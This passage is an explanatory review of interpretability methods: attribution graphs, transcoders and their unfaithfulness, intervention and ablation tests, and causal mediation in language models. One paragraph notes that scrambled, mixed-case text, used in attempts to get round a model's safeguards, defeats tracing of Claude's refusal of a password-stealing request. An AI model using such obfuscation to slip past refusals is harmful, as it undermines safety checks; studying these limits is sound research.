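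Their most detailed case is the MIT licence, a short legal text that accompanies much free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a memorised correction. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list group. Its "say sell" features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the whole sequence.

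These are different theories of what the model has learned, and they predict different behaviour on a licence it has never seen. Lange and colleagues tested the verb-list features and found them active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing the features moderately in the negative direction made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

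This is good evidence that Gemma's output responds consistently to those directions, but weaker evidence that Gemma normally uses them for the MIT licence, since a model can respond to a change in something it doesn't ordinarily rely on. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right here and the per-layer transcoder could have invented the middle step.

Some readers doubted that the toy result matters. One said that unfaithfulness is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test with values other than +1 and −1. The reply was that two different methods can agree even on unfamiliar inputs, just as repeated addition and long multiplication give the same product for any pair of whole numbers. The reader's test would be useful, but a feature chain also implies what would happen if someone removed a middle step. The XOR graph's predictions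 about such removals are wrong, whether or not any ordinary input reveals the error.

In the Dallas graph, the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could be partly an artefact. A cross-layer "Dallas" feature could write directly to late layers something that Claude actually works out by way of Texas. If so, the graph overstates how much Claude uses the shortcut. The "Texas" step appeared despite a training incentive to leave out middle steps, which is slight evidence that Claude uses that step.

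### Merged steps

Ameisen and colleagues wanted CLTs to merge repeated features across layers, and skipping is the harmful side of this merging. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so old information fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. Per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification with a new feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph of the team's 18-layer research model contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT merges them into features in the first layer.

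Merging makes graphs much easier to read. In one comparison, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Merging also makes tracing more reliable in one respect, because without it, one missing feature in a long run of copies can break the path back to the prompt.

But not all the Copenhagen features are copies. In the per-layer graph, they activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another in later layers. The CLT graph shows only a single step from the city to the country. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is unfaithful if the research model's own layers reinforce one another in this way.

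Lange and colleagues suggest distinguishing a harmless merger from a skipped step by blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should persist if both layers independently add to the same feature, but fail if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result, as in the XOR network.

### Invented steps

A transcoder can also contain a step that the original model lacks. Olah shows this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons per number are enough:

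|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One neuron handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones. A transcoder trained on random sparse lists learns nearly the same solution. Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, in the training data. When this list made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that detected the whole list and output the full answer. The original network has no such mechanism and treats each number separately.

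Training favours the invented feature because it replaces three active features with one. Inventing it requires both repeated data and pressure towards sparsity, and in Olah's experiments the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the new feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its value to the first three outputs. For the repeated list, it writes 3 − 2 = 1 in each place, which is correct. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the real network outputs 0.9, 1, 1. The feature's value also falls to 0.9, so if the ordinary features stay inactive, the transcoder outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. The second output now depends on the first input in the transcoder, although it doesn't in the real network.

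Training data for language models is full of repeated text, such as the MIT licence. The CLT may therefore have memorised the licence while Gemma relied more on general grammar. We can't tell from Olah's network whether this happened, but the network does show that a memorisation feature in a graph is poor evidence of memorisation in the model.

### Matching the response to small changes

The example above also points to a remedy. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output would change for a small change in each input. For the repeated list, the part of the table that covers the first three numbers is:

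| | Real network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The outputs match exactly, but the Jacobians are quite different. Olah proposes adding a penalty for this difference to the training objective:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Calculating the full tables for a real model would take a great deal of computation. It takes much less to pick a random direction, work out how each layer responds to a small change in that direction, and penalise the difference between the responses. Averaged over many directions, this penalty is equivalent to one calculated from the full tables. In the absolute-value network, the penalty removed the memorisation feature but left some ordinary features slightly distorted.

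A transcoder can partly get around this test as well, by learning features with large weights that are only barely active. These features change the Jacobian a lot while adding little to some forms of the sparsity penalty. Olah also doesn't want a perfect match. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, those neurons also respond a little to nine other things, and a good transcoder should leave out those side effects. Olah presents all this as preliminary, comparable to a few minutes' talk at a lab meeting.

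Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, have since measured how closely a transcoder's Jacobian matches the MLP's. In Gemma 3 4B, a newer open model, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Almost all of that came from features that closely copy single neurons, which reached about 0.3 on their own, while the rest reached about 0.05. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were also neuron copies. In a transcoder with a million features, about 22,000 reappeared, which is close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480 when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

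They also looked briefly at two open CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the model, and they suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the original. This fits the argument of Lange and colleagues but supports it only weakly, since a genuine feature spread over many neurons wouldn't resemble any one of them either. The figure of 0.3 is also hard to interpret, because Olah's argument implies that even a good transcoder would score below 1, and nobody knows how far below. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured only responses to very small changes, not the large ones that researchers make when they switch a feature off.

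### Agreement fades over many layers

To measure the effect of larger changes, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared how the two models' internal states shifted in later layers. They tried three kinds of change: adding a random direction, adding the direction a feature detects, and altering a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last kind the most realistic.

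One layer after the change, the two models agreed fairly well. The cosine similarity between the shifts in their states was about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and the normalised error was about 0.4. If the shifts are equally large, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4.

The errors compounded over further layers. The direction of the shift gradually became less accurate, while its size could be badly wrong. Bigger dictionaries were slightly worse for direction and clearly worse for size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause the errors in size. In the original model, the denominators limit the effect of a large change by rescaling the residual stream when it grows, but the local replacement model keeps them fixed and so lacks this limit.

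Per-layer transcoders had no clear advantage. Their direction scores were similar, and their errors were smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster in the largest versions. The experiment also held attention patterns fixed in both models, so it couldn't detect disagreement caused by the original model attending to something else after a change.

This makes chains that span many layers of the original model less reliable than those that span few, even when the graph shows only a few steps. A CLT graph might show two hops where the model has passed the information through fifteen layers. A graph is also a better guide to whether one feature promotes or suppresses another than to how strongly it does so. For example, it is safer to claim that Texas features promote "Austin" than that they account for 60% of the push towards it.

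Experiments such as the one where Claude answered "Sacramento" can succeed despite these results, partly because they test the graph less strictly. They usually change a whole supernode and check whether the effect goes in the expected direction. Predictions about single features also hold up reasonably well over a few layers, where the graph's ranking of effects correlates with the measured effects. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also points out that Claude itself produced "Sacramento". If the replacement model had badly misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that failed to appear in Claude. This kind of check is partly independent of the transcoder, but it supports the overall effect more than each intermediate step.

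### Why attention moved the information

The graph leaves out some parts of the computation, however good the transcoder is. The largest gap comes from freezing the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude completes with "Sally". In the graph, "Sally" features at the earlier mention feed "say Sally" features at the end, so a reader learns little more than that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text.

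The graph leaves out the interesting part, which earlier research on small models had already found. Attention heads called induction heads attend to whatever came after a previous occurrence of the current word. Here the current word is "Aunt", so they attend to "Sally".

The gap is more serious when the attention pattern contains the answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph, the answer "B" comes from a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", which doesn't explain how Claude knew that 1945 was right. They later found three features that appear to be active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these played a crucial part. Their account of how the features steer attention still included much conjecture.

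An analyst could easily fill this gap with a post-hoc narrative without anyone noticing. Knowing that Claude answered correctly, the analyst might label the feature "correct option" and say that Claude recalled the date, although nothing in the graph supports this. The Dallas graph predates a method that Anthropic researchers published later in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online research series. The method explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these explanations to the graphs.

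### Missing causes and suppressed features

Error nodes also leave gaps, because nothing feeds into them and any path traced back to one stops there. In many graphs this is a minor problem, but in some the error nodes hide nearly everything. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for password-stealing software with the letters scrambled and the capitals mixed up. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Such text is rare in the transcoder's training data. Attempts to get round a model's safeguards often use it, so the method may fail on some of the cases people most want to understand.

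A graph can also miss a cause because it contains only active features, and a model's answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. A full explanation of why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph has no nodes for them.

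By comparing prompts, researchers can find features whose inactivity matters. Ameisen and colleagues used "Michael Jordan" and the invented name "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active for at least one of them. This works when researchers already suspect what to compare. The transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt, and there is no easy way to pick out the few that matter.

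### Connections that serve no purpose

An analyst may invent a reason for an edge even when the edge is accurate. A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions inevitably overlap. Unrelated features can therefore have a strong connection. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

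*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example from a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The model was completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" and had reached the token "IN", so the correct next token was "E". The strongest direct connection from "IN" went to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model still avoids predicting "utions" because other contributions outweigh this connection.

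To look for more cases, Turner and colleagues scored the connections in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much worse the model's predictions become without it. Large connections were often neither effective nor helpful. The connection to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN". When they ranked the connections from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often. In other cases the largest connections made sense. For example, one feature for Chinese text was most strongly connected to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters.

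Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering out interference isn't enough to produce a small, readable diagram of the whole model, and that such a diagram would need a better choice of units. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs expanded the model to about 331 million weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats, which lowers that probability by less than about 10%, but still left tens of millions of weights. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were also helpful on average.

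Graphs for a single prompt avoid much of this interference, because a connection contributes nothing when its source is inactive. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say this was their main reason for studying such graphs. But they don't remove interference between features that are active together. "IN" does push towards "utions" in the example above, so that edge belongs in a graph, but it would be a mistake to explain it by saying that the model had considered a word ending in "INutions". Similarly, the small negative edge from "country names" to "say Austin" in the invented graph earlier might reflect a rule against naming countries or might be an accident of geometry, and we can't tell which from its size.

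### Studying the model's own neurons

Researchers could avoid these problems by studying the model's own neurons instead of a replacement model, as Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire propose. In the XOR network, a graph of the neurons would contain both steps, because the neurons carry them out. It could contain a memorisation unit like Olah's only if the model itself had one.

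The main practical worry is that a neuron graph would be too large, because most neurons have some activation on every token. Tigges and colleagues report that few of those activations matter. They tested an open Qwen model made up of many small sub-networks called experts, only some of which are active on each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the active experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%.

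inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that this figure came from one model and left out an expert that is always active. The reply covers 23 open models and asks how many neurons each one must keep per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A graph of a large model's neurons would therefore still need heavy pruning and grouping, with all the choices those involve.

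Shabalin and Piotrowski give both sides some support. A model that keeps only its most active neurons predicts text poorly. With a small trained correction to each layer's output, its predictions came closer to the original model's than those of a model built from transcoders, although it reproduced the internal values less accurately. The correction is also learned, but it is much simpler than a transcoder. Neurons did worse than transcoder features at picking out specific two-word phrases. For about three-quarters of the phrases tested, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, but almost no neurons were. They aren't sure whether the original model represents such phrases as separate units or whether the transcoder added them.

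Using neurons also leaves the gaps that come from the graph method. Ameisen and colleagues say neurons can replace transcoder features without changing the other steps, which include freezing attention and showing only active units. Neurons also need labels, as features do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and a model given a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. Using the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

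Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, with positive and negative activations counted separately. This figure also depends on judgement, as Cammarata says it varies with how weak an activation can be and still count, and with what the analyst regards as "one thing". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure but hasn't published results yet.

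Shone and Dunlap, who also favour neurons, describe one in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention "John". An analyst who relied on that description would have the right unit and the right edge to the output, but would misdescribe what the neuron does.

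## Testing one step: interventions on features and edges

Each arrow in a feature chain implies that changing the feature at its start should change the feature at its end. Researchers can check this by making the change in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated California ones. This test gives much stronger evidence than the graph alone, but the same arrow can pass or fail depending on what replaces the feature, how many features change at once and where the researcher measures the effect.

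### The basic test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Work out from the graph how the next feature and the output should respond if one feature changes by a given amount.
2. Run the original model on the same prompt and make that change.
3. Measure the next feature and the logits.
4. Compare the measurements with the prediction.

A researcher can change a neuron's value directly, but a transcoder feature isn't part of the model, so the researcher has to work through its decoder vector. To remove a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4.0, for example, the researcher subtracts 4.0 times its decoder vector from the MLP's output, lets the rest of the model run, and uses the transcoder to read off the later features.

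The prediction follows from the edge formula. If the source feature *s* changes and no other feature switches on or off, the direct effect on the target *t* is

change in pre-activation of t = (new a(s) − old a(s)) × w(s→t)

In the invented example from the first section, the weight from "Texas" to "say Austin" was 0.5, and "say Austin" had a pre-activation of 3.5. The table shows what the formula predicts for five common interventions. The average (1.0) and the value from another prompt (0.4) are also invented.

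| Intervention | New "Texas" value | Change in "say Austin" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2.0 | What if the feature contributed nothing? |
| Mean ablation | 1.0 | −1.5 | What if it were only as active as it is on average? |
| Resample ablation | 0.4 | −1.8 | What if it were as active as it is on another prompt? |
| Negative steering (× −1) | −4.0 | −4.0 | What if it pushed just as hard the other way? |
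| Amplification (× 2) | 8.0 | +2.0 | What if it were twice as strong? |

### What to put in the feature's place

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is an arbitrary value for the model. There is no reason to expect zero to be a component's neutral state. This matters less for a sparse feature, which is zero on most tokens, than for an attention head, whose output is almost never zero.

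*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the comparison prompts. This helps researchers isolate one task from general work such as processing grammar.

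The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are used for comparison. If every comparison prompt asks for a capital city, the "say a capital" features will be about equally active on all of them. Mean ablation will then barely change these features, and a researcher might conclude that they don't matter even if the model couldn't answer without them.

Resample ablation is a form of patching, in which a researcher copies a value from one run of a model into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two directions for patching. Noising copies a value from a run on an altered prompt into the original run, to test whether the original value was necessary for the model's behavior. Denoising copies one value from the original run into the altered run, to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behavior.

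In the Dallas example, the altered prompt could name Oakland, which is in California. For noising, researchers would run the Dallas prompt with the Texas features set to their Oakland values and check whether the model stops answering "Austin". For denoising, they would run the Oakland prompt with those features set to their Dallas values and check whether the model starts answering "Austin". If the model can also go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", the Texas features could be sufficient without being necessary.

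Ameisen and colleagues often had to steer features past zero, to negative multiples of their original values, before the output changed meaningfully. When they added a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, they often made it much stronger than it normally gets. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the graph has the features' roles right. They may be right, but a transcoder feature never has a negative activation in an ordinary run. Negative steering can therefore show that a direction moves the output, but it doesn't show how much the feature's normal activity contributed.

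### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts false or contradictory information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. Giving the Texas features their Oakland values is mostly deletion, while activating the California features as well is spoofing.

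To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage on average. They tried this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the damage from the best constant was only a fraction of the damage from the usual methods:

- 11% of the damage from zero ablation
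- 18% of the damage from resample ablation
- 33% of the damage from mean ablation

They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the usual methods measure. They tested attention heads and whole MLPs, so the fractions could be quite different for single features. Using the best constant also makes each component look as unimportant as possible. This is appropriate for measuring how well the model could do without the component, but not for every question.

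### Matching the prediction to the intervention

The choice of replacement also affects which prediction to test. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows this in a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows the real fly's. The model has only 604 types of connection, so Dhawan could intervene on every one. In ten trained versions of the model, and for two responses to moving stripes, Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with zero, its average over other films, or its signal during the other response.

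Dhawan then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the measured effects with attribution scores, which estimate each effect without running the experiment. This correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. It was 0.872 when the scores and the experiment both used the average as the replacement, but 0.126 when the scores were calculated with zero as the replacement and the experiment used the average.

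For example, suppose one connection carries a signal of 10 and has an average of 9.5, while another carries 3 and has an average of 0. Replacing the signals with zero changes them by 10 and 3, so the first connection looks more important. Replacing them with their averages changes them by 0.5 and 3, so the second looks more important.

The mismatched scores were still useful for finding the most important connections. Matched scores ranked a true top-20 connection above one outside the top 20 in 97% of comparisons, and mismatched scores did so in 93%. But the top 20 depended on the intervention, and only about six connections were in it under all three kinds of replacement.

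An edge in an attribution graph is the source's activation times a weight, so it measures the source's contribution relative to an activation of zero. To predict the effect of mean ablation, a researcher should instead multiply the weight by the difference between the activation and its mean. Otherwise a correct edge can appear to fail the test. This arithmetic applies to both the fly model and language models, though the fly model's exact correlations won't carry over.

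### Features that write to many layers

Intervening on a cross-layer feature requires a special procedure because the feature writes to several layers. Suppose a researcher adds a feature's decoder vectors at layers 2 and 3 while the model runs. Layer 3 may already respond to the change at layer 2, so adding the layer 3 vector could count the same effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance, and hold them fixed. The model runs freely only after the last layer in the range. They also freeze the attention patterns, as in the graph.

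The drawback is that MLPs within the range can't respond to the change. No single range measures a feature's whole effect, because a short range leaves out some of what the feature writes and a long one blocks some of the features that would have passed the effect on. Iterative patching instead includes the MLPs' responses by recalculating the features within the range, but errors build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the model's state.

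Constrained patching is also almost certain to confirm direct edges, because with attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next comes from nearly the same linear calculation that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that this confirmation is "nearly forced", and guaranteed if the patching range ends at the target feature's layer.

An intervention is most informative about effects further downstream. If a researcher suppresses "Dallas" and the "Texas" features weaken, that adds little to what the graph already showed. If "say Austin" and the logit of "Austin" also fall, the result is informative because the original model's own MLPs could have responded differently.

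### Acronyms and basketball

Ameisen and colleagues ran these tests on several of their published graphs. In one, their research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They reversed the sign of one supernode at a time and measured the others. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for saying its first letter, and suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the supernode for saying "DA".

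Other steps were harder to confirm. Reversing the "say A" group barely changed the answer, and the researchers saw an effect only when they set the group to −5 times its original value. They point out that this group has only one feature, while the corresponding group for D has six, and that it acts indirectly. This explanation is reasonable, but a prediction is less likely to fail if researchers can keep strengthening the intervention until something happens.

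The test on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is more convincing because the graph also predicts where there should be little effect. The graph has two parallel paths to "basketball", one from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the features at the start of the other path. If the interventions had simply disrupted the model, they would probably have weakened both paths.

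### The sum that was too neat

The addition graph for 36 + 59 in Claude also has separate paths. One computes the last digit, others estimate the size of the sum, and together they produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the "6 + 9" and "sum ends in 5" features weakened too, but the features for a sum of around 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the "around 92" features and left the last-digit features mostly intact.

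With the "6" features suppressed, Claude confidently answered 98. An appealing explanation is that it added the remaining 9 to itself to get 18, kept the 8 as the last digit, and took the 90 from the other path.

By the same explanation, suppressing the "9" features instead should make Claude add 6 to itself to get 12 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such "numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

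This explanation is a post-hoc narrative about an intervention. It fitted the first result because someone devised it after seeing that result, and it failed on the next case. The two experiments support the broader claim that one path controls the last digit and another the approximate size, since both answers stayed in the nineties while the last digit changed. They don't show what the last-digit path does when one of its inputs is suppressed. The researchers also gave the features negative values instead of removing them, so there was little reason to expect the answer to be the sum of the remaining digits.

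### From selected cases to many edges

Ameisen and colleagues call the validation in their case studies "very coarse". They changed whole supernodes, checked only the direction of the effects, and typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to find out whether a feature can affect the output, since a badly chosen range can hide a real effect. But the largest effect is usually bigger than a typical one, so it's a poor estimate of how much the feature matters.

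They also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in each graph over a three-layer range starting at its own layer, and recorded how much the later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence score, which adds up all the paths from one feature to another. Few pairs of features had high influence but no measured effect, or low influence but a large effect.

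This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the original model, though a correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variation in the rankings unexplained. The influence score ignores signs, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of each effect. The test therefore couldn't detect when a graph shows one feature promoting another that it really suppresses. Some of the agreement comes from direct edges, where the method nearly guarantees it.

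Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, did check signs, and on a much larger scale. For each of 300 conversations, they built one graph using features that describe a whole turn instead of a single token, and two more using other kinds of feature for comparison. In each graph, they tested the 40 cross-layer edges with the highest weights, for a total of 36,000 interventions on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model.

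Each intervention added a small fixed amount of the source feature's direction throughout a turn, then measured the target's pre-activation. The effect had the predicted sign in about 100% of cases overall and at least 95% in every graph. The predicted and measured sizes agreed less well, especially in longer conversations. Der and colleagues say the decline is consistent with nonlinear effects, which a linear estimate leaves out and which build up over longer text.

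The near-perfect result for signs is less impressive than it sounds, because the edge weights come from derivatives, which describe the response to a very small change, and the experiment made a fairly small change. The test also left out weaker edges, which are more likely to have the wrong sign. The sizes, however, could disagree even if every edge were right, because an edge weight depends on how active the source was, while the experiment pushed every source by the same amount.

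### When a change switches features on or off

A linear prediction can fail badly if an intervention changes which features are active. This is a particular problem for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. In an invented example, an autoencoder keeps the top two features, and "US state" ranks second. If an intervention lowers the score of "US state" just enough to drop it to third, the autoencoder sets it to zero and keeps another feature instead.

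| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| "US state" | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| "Oklahoma" | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |

"Oklahoma" replaces "US state", whereas a standard graph predicts that the only change will be a fall in "US state" from 3.0 to 2.8.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases, across five pairs of public TopK autoencoders for small language models. To account for this, Li applies the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of inactive features, and then selects the top features again. On one pair, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For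 autoencoders that keep every positive score, the error was much smaller to begin with and fell from 0.075 to 0.022.

The new selection predicted the features better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the output worse. Li put the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 logits with the new selection and 0.146 with the standard graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, which is also lower than the new selection's.

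The table above helps explain this. The scores barely moved, which suggests that the model's internal state barely moved too, but the list of active features changed a lot. In the real autoencoders, the features that switched on or off implied a change in the model's internal state 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change. A change in the autoencoder's reconstruction error cancelled the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed.

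So when a feature switches on after an intervention, this may be due more to the autoencoder's cutoff than to the model. Measuring the model's output avoids this problem, as does measuring the feature's score before the cutoff, which Der and colleagues did. The features of Ameisen and colleagues also have thresholds and can switch abruptly, but Li didn't test features of that kind.

### What a positive result supports

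Suppose a researcher zeroes the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt, and both "say Austin" and the logit of "Austin" fall by about the predicted amounts, while similar changes to unrelated features have much smaller effects. The researcher can then conclude that on this prompt, with attention fixed, removing this much "Texas" activity weakens "say Austin" and makes the answer "Austin" less likely. The researcher would have to test other prompts and intervention strengths separately. The result also doesn't show that "Dallas" affects the answer through "Texas", which is a question about mediation.

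An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) found in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* that replacing a single cross-layer feature often had no effect, which they attributed to redundancy and compensation by other features. A feature might also have no effect because it is irrelevant. Suppressing similar features together can help distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to test whole supernodes, even though we learn less about any one feature.

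## Testing the chain: does the effect pass through the middle step?

Suppose a researcher has confirmed both arrows of the Dallas chain in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakens the "Texas" features, and suppressing "Texas" lowers the logit of "Austin". It seems to follow that "Dallas" leads to "Austin" by way of Texas, but it doesn't. An invented network with three values shows why:

- B = A
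- C = ReLU(B − A + 1)

A changes B. B also changes C, since if A stays at 0 while B goes from 0 to 1, C rises from 1 to 2. But in an ordinary run B copies A, so when A is 1, C = ReLU(1 − 1 + 1) = 1, the same as when A is 0. Both links are real, but changing A doesn't change C, because A also affects C by a route that avoids B, and the two effects cancel.

### When dependence carries along a chain

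Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers should expect this problem. Counterfactual dependence is not transitive, meaning that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life, since the hiker would also have survived without it.

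Dependence does carry through from A to C if A can set B to every value B can take and every route from A to C passes through B. The invented network meets the first condition but not the second. Mueller thinks most features and neurons fail both, because many other units also influence B and the number of routes around B grows rapidly with depth. The whole residual stream could serve as a bottleneck, but no label as simple as "Texas" could describe it.

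Exact cancellation is probably rare. More often, A strongly affects B and B strongly affects the output, but A has only a small effect on the output. Mueller therefore recommends reading each edge as a claim about the two nodes it joins, and staying agnostic about nodes further apart.

Features with little effect on the output are still worth keeping, because they can explain why later features activate, just as the boulder explains why the hiker ducks. In Pythia 70M, a small open model, Mueller traced the inputs to a feature that helps continue numbered lists. Earlier work had shown nothing leading into this feature. Mueller's graph showed detectors for single numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. These detectors explain how the feature arises, even if they barely change the final answer.

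### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the Dallas graph, a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" bypasses Texas. The direct route and the route through Texas both favour "Austin", so they don't cancel, but we can't tell from the arrows alone how much of the influence goes through Texas. Researchers measure this with causal mediation analysis, in which an intermediate cause is called a mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses this analysis as a common framework for interpretability research.

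In an invented example, a researcher runs one prompt about Dallas and another about Oakland, and scores each run by the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". A positive score means the model gives "Austin" a higher probability than "Sacramento". The researcher also patches the state features from each run into the other.

| City in the prompt | State features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 6 |
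| Dallas | California | 2 |
| Oakland | Texas | 1 |
| Oakland | California | −5 |

If Y(city, state) is the score, and the ordinary Oakland run is the baseline, the three effects are:

- Total effect = Y(Dallas, Texas) − Y(Oakland, California) = 6 − (−5) = 11
- Direct effect = Y(Dallas, California) − Y(Oakland, California) = 2 − (−5) = 7
- Indirect effect = Y(Oakland, Texas) − Y(Oakland, California) = 1 − (−5) = 6

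The total effect is what happens when the city changes and everything else responds. For the direct effect, the city changes but the state features keep their Oakland values. For the indirect effect, the city stays the same and the state features change as they would have if the city had changed.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 13, not 11, because the two inputs interact. Switching the state features to Texas adds 6 when the prompt mentions Oakland, but only 4 when it mentions Dallas and the model already leans towards "Austin". In the invented graph from the first section, the two routes added up only because everything was linear. A real model is not linear, so some gap is normal.

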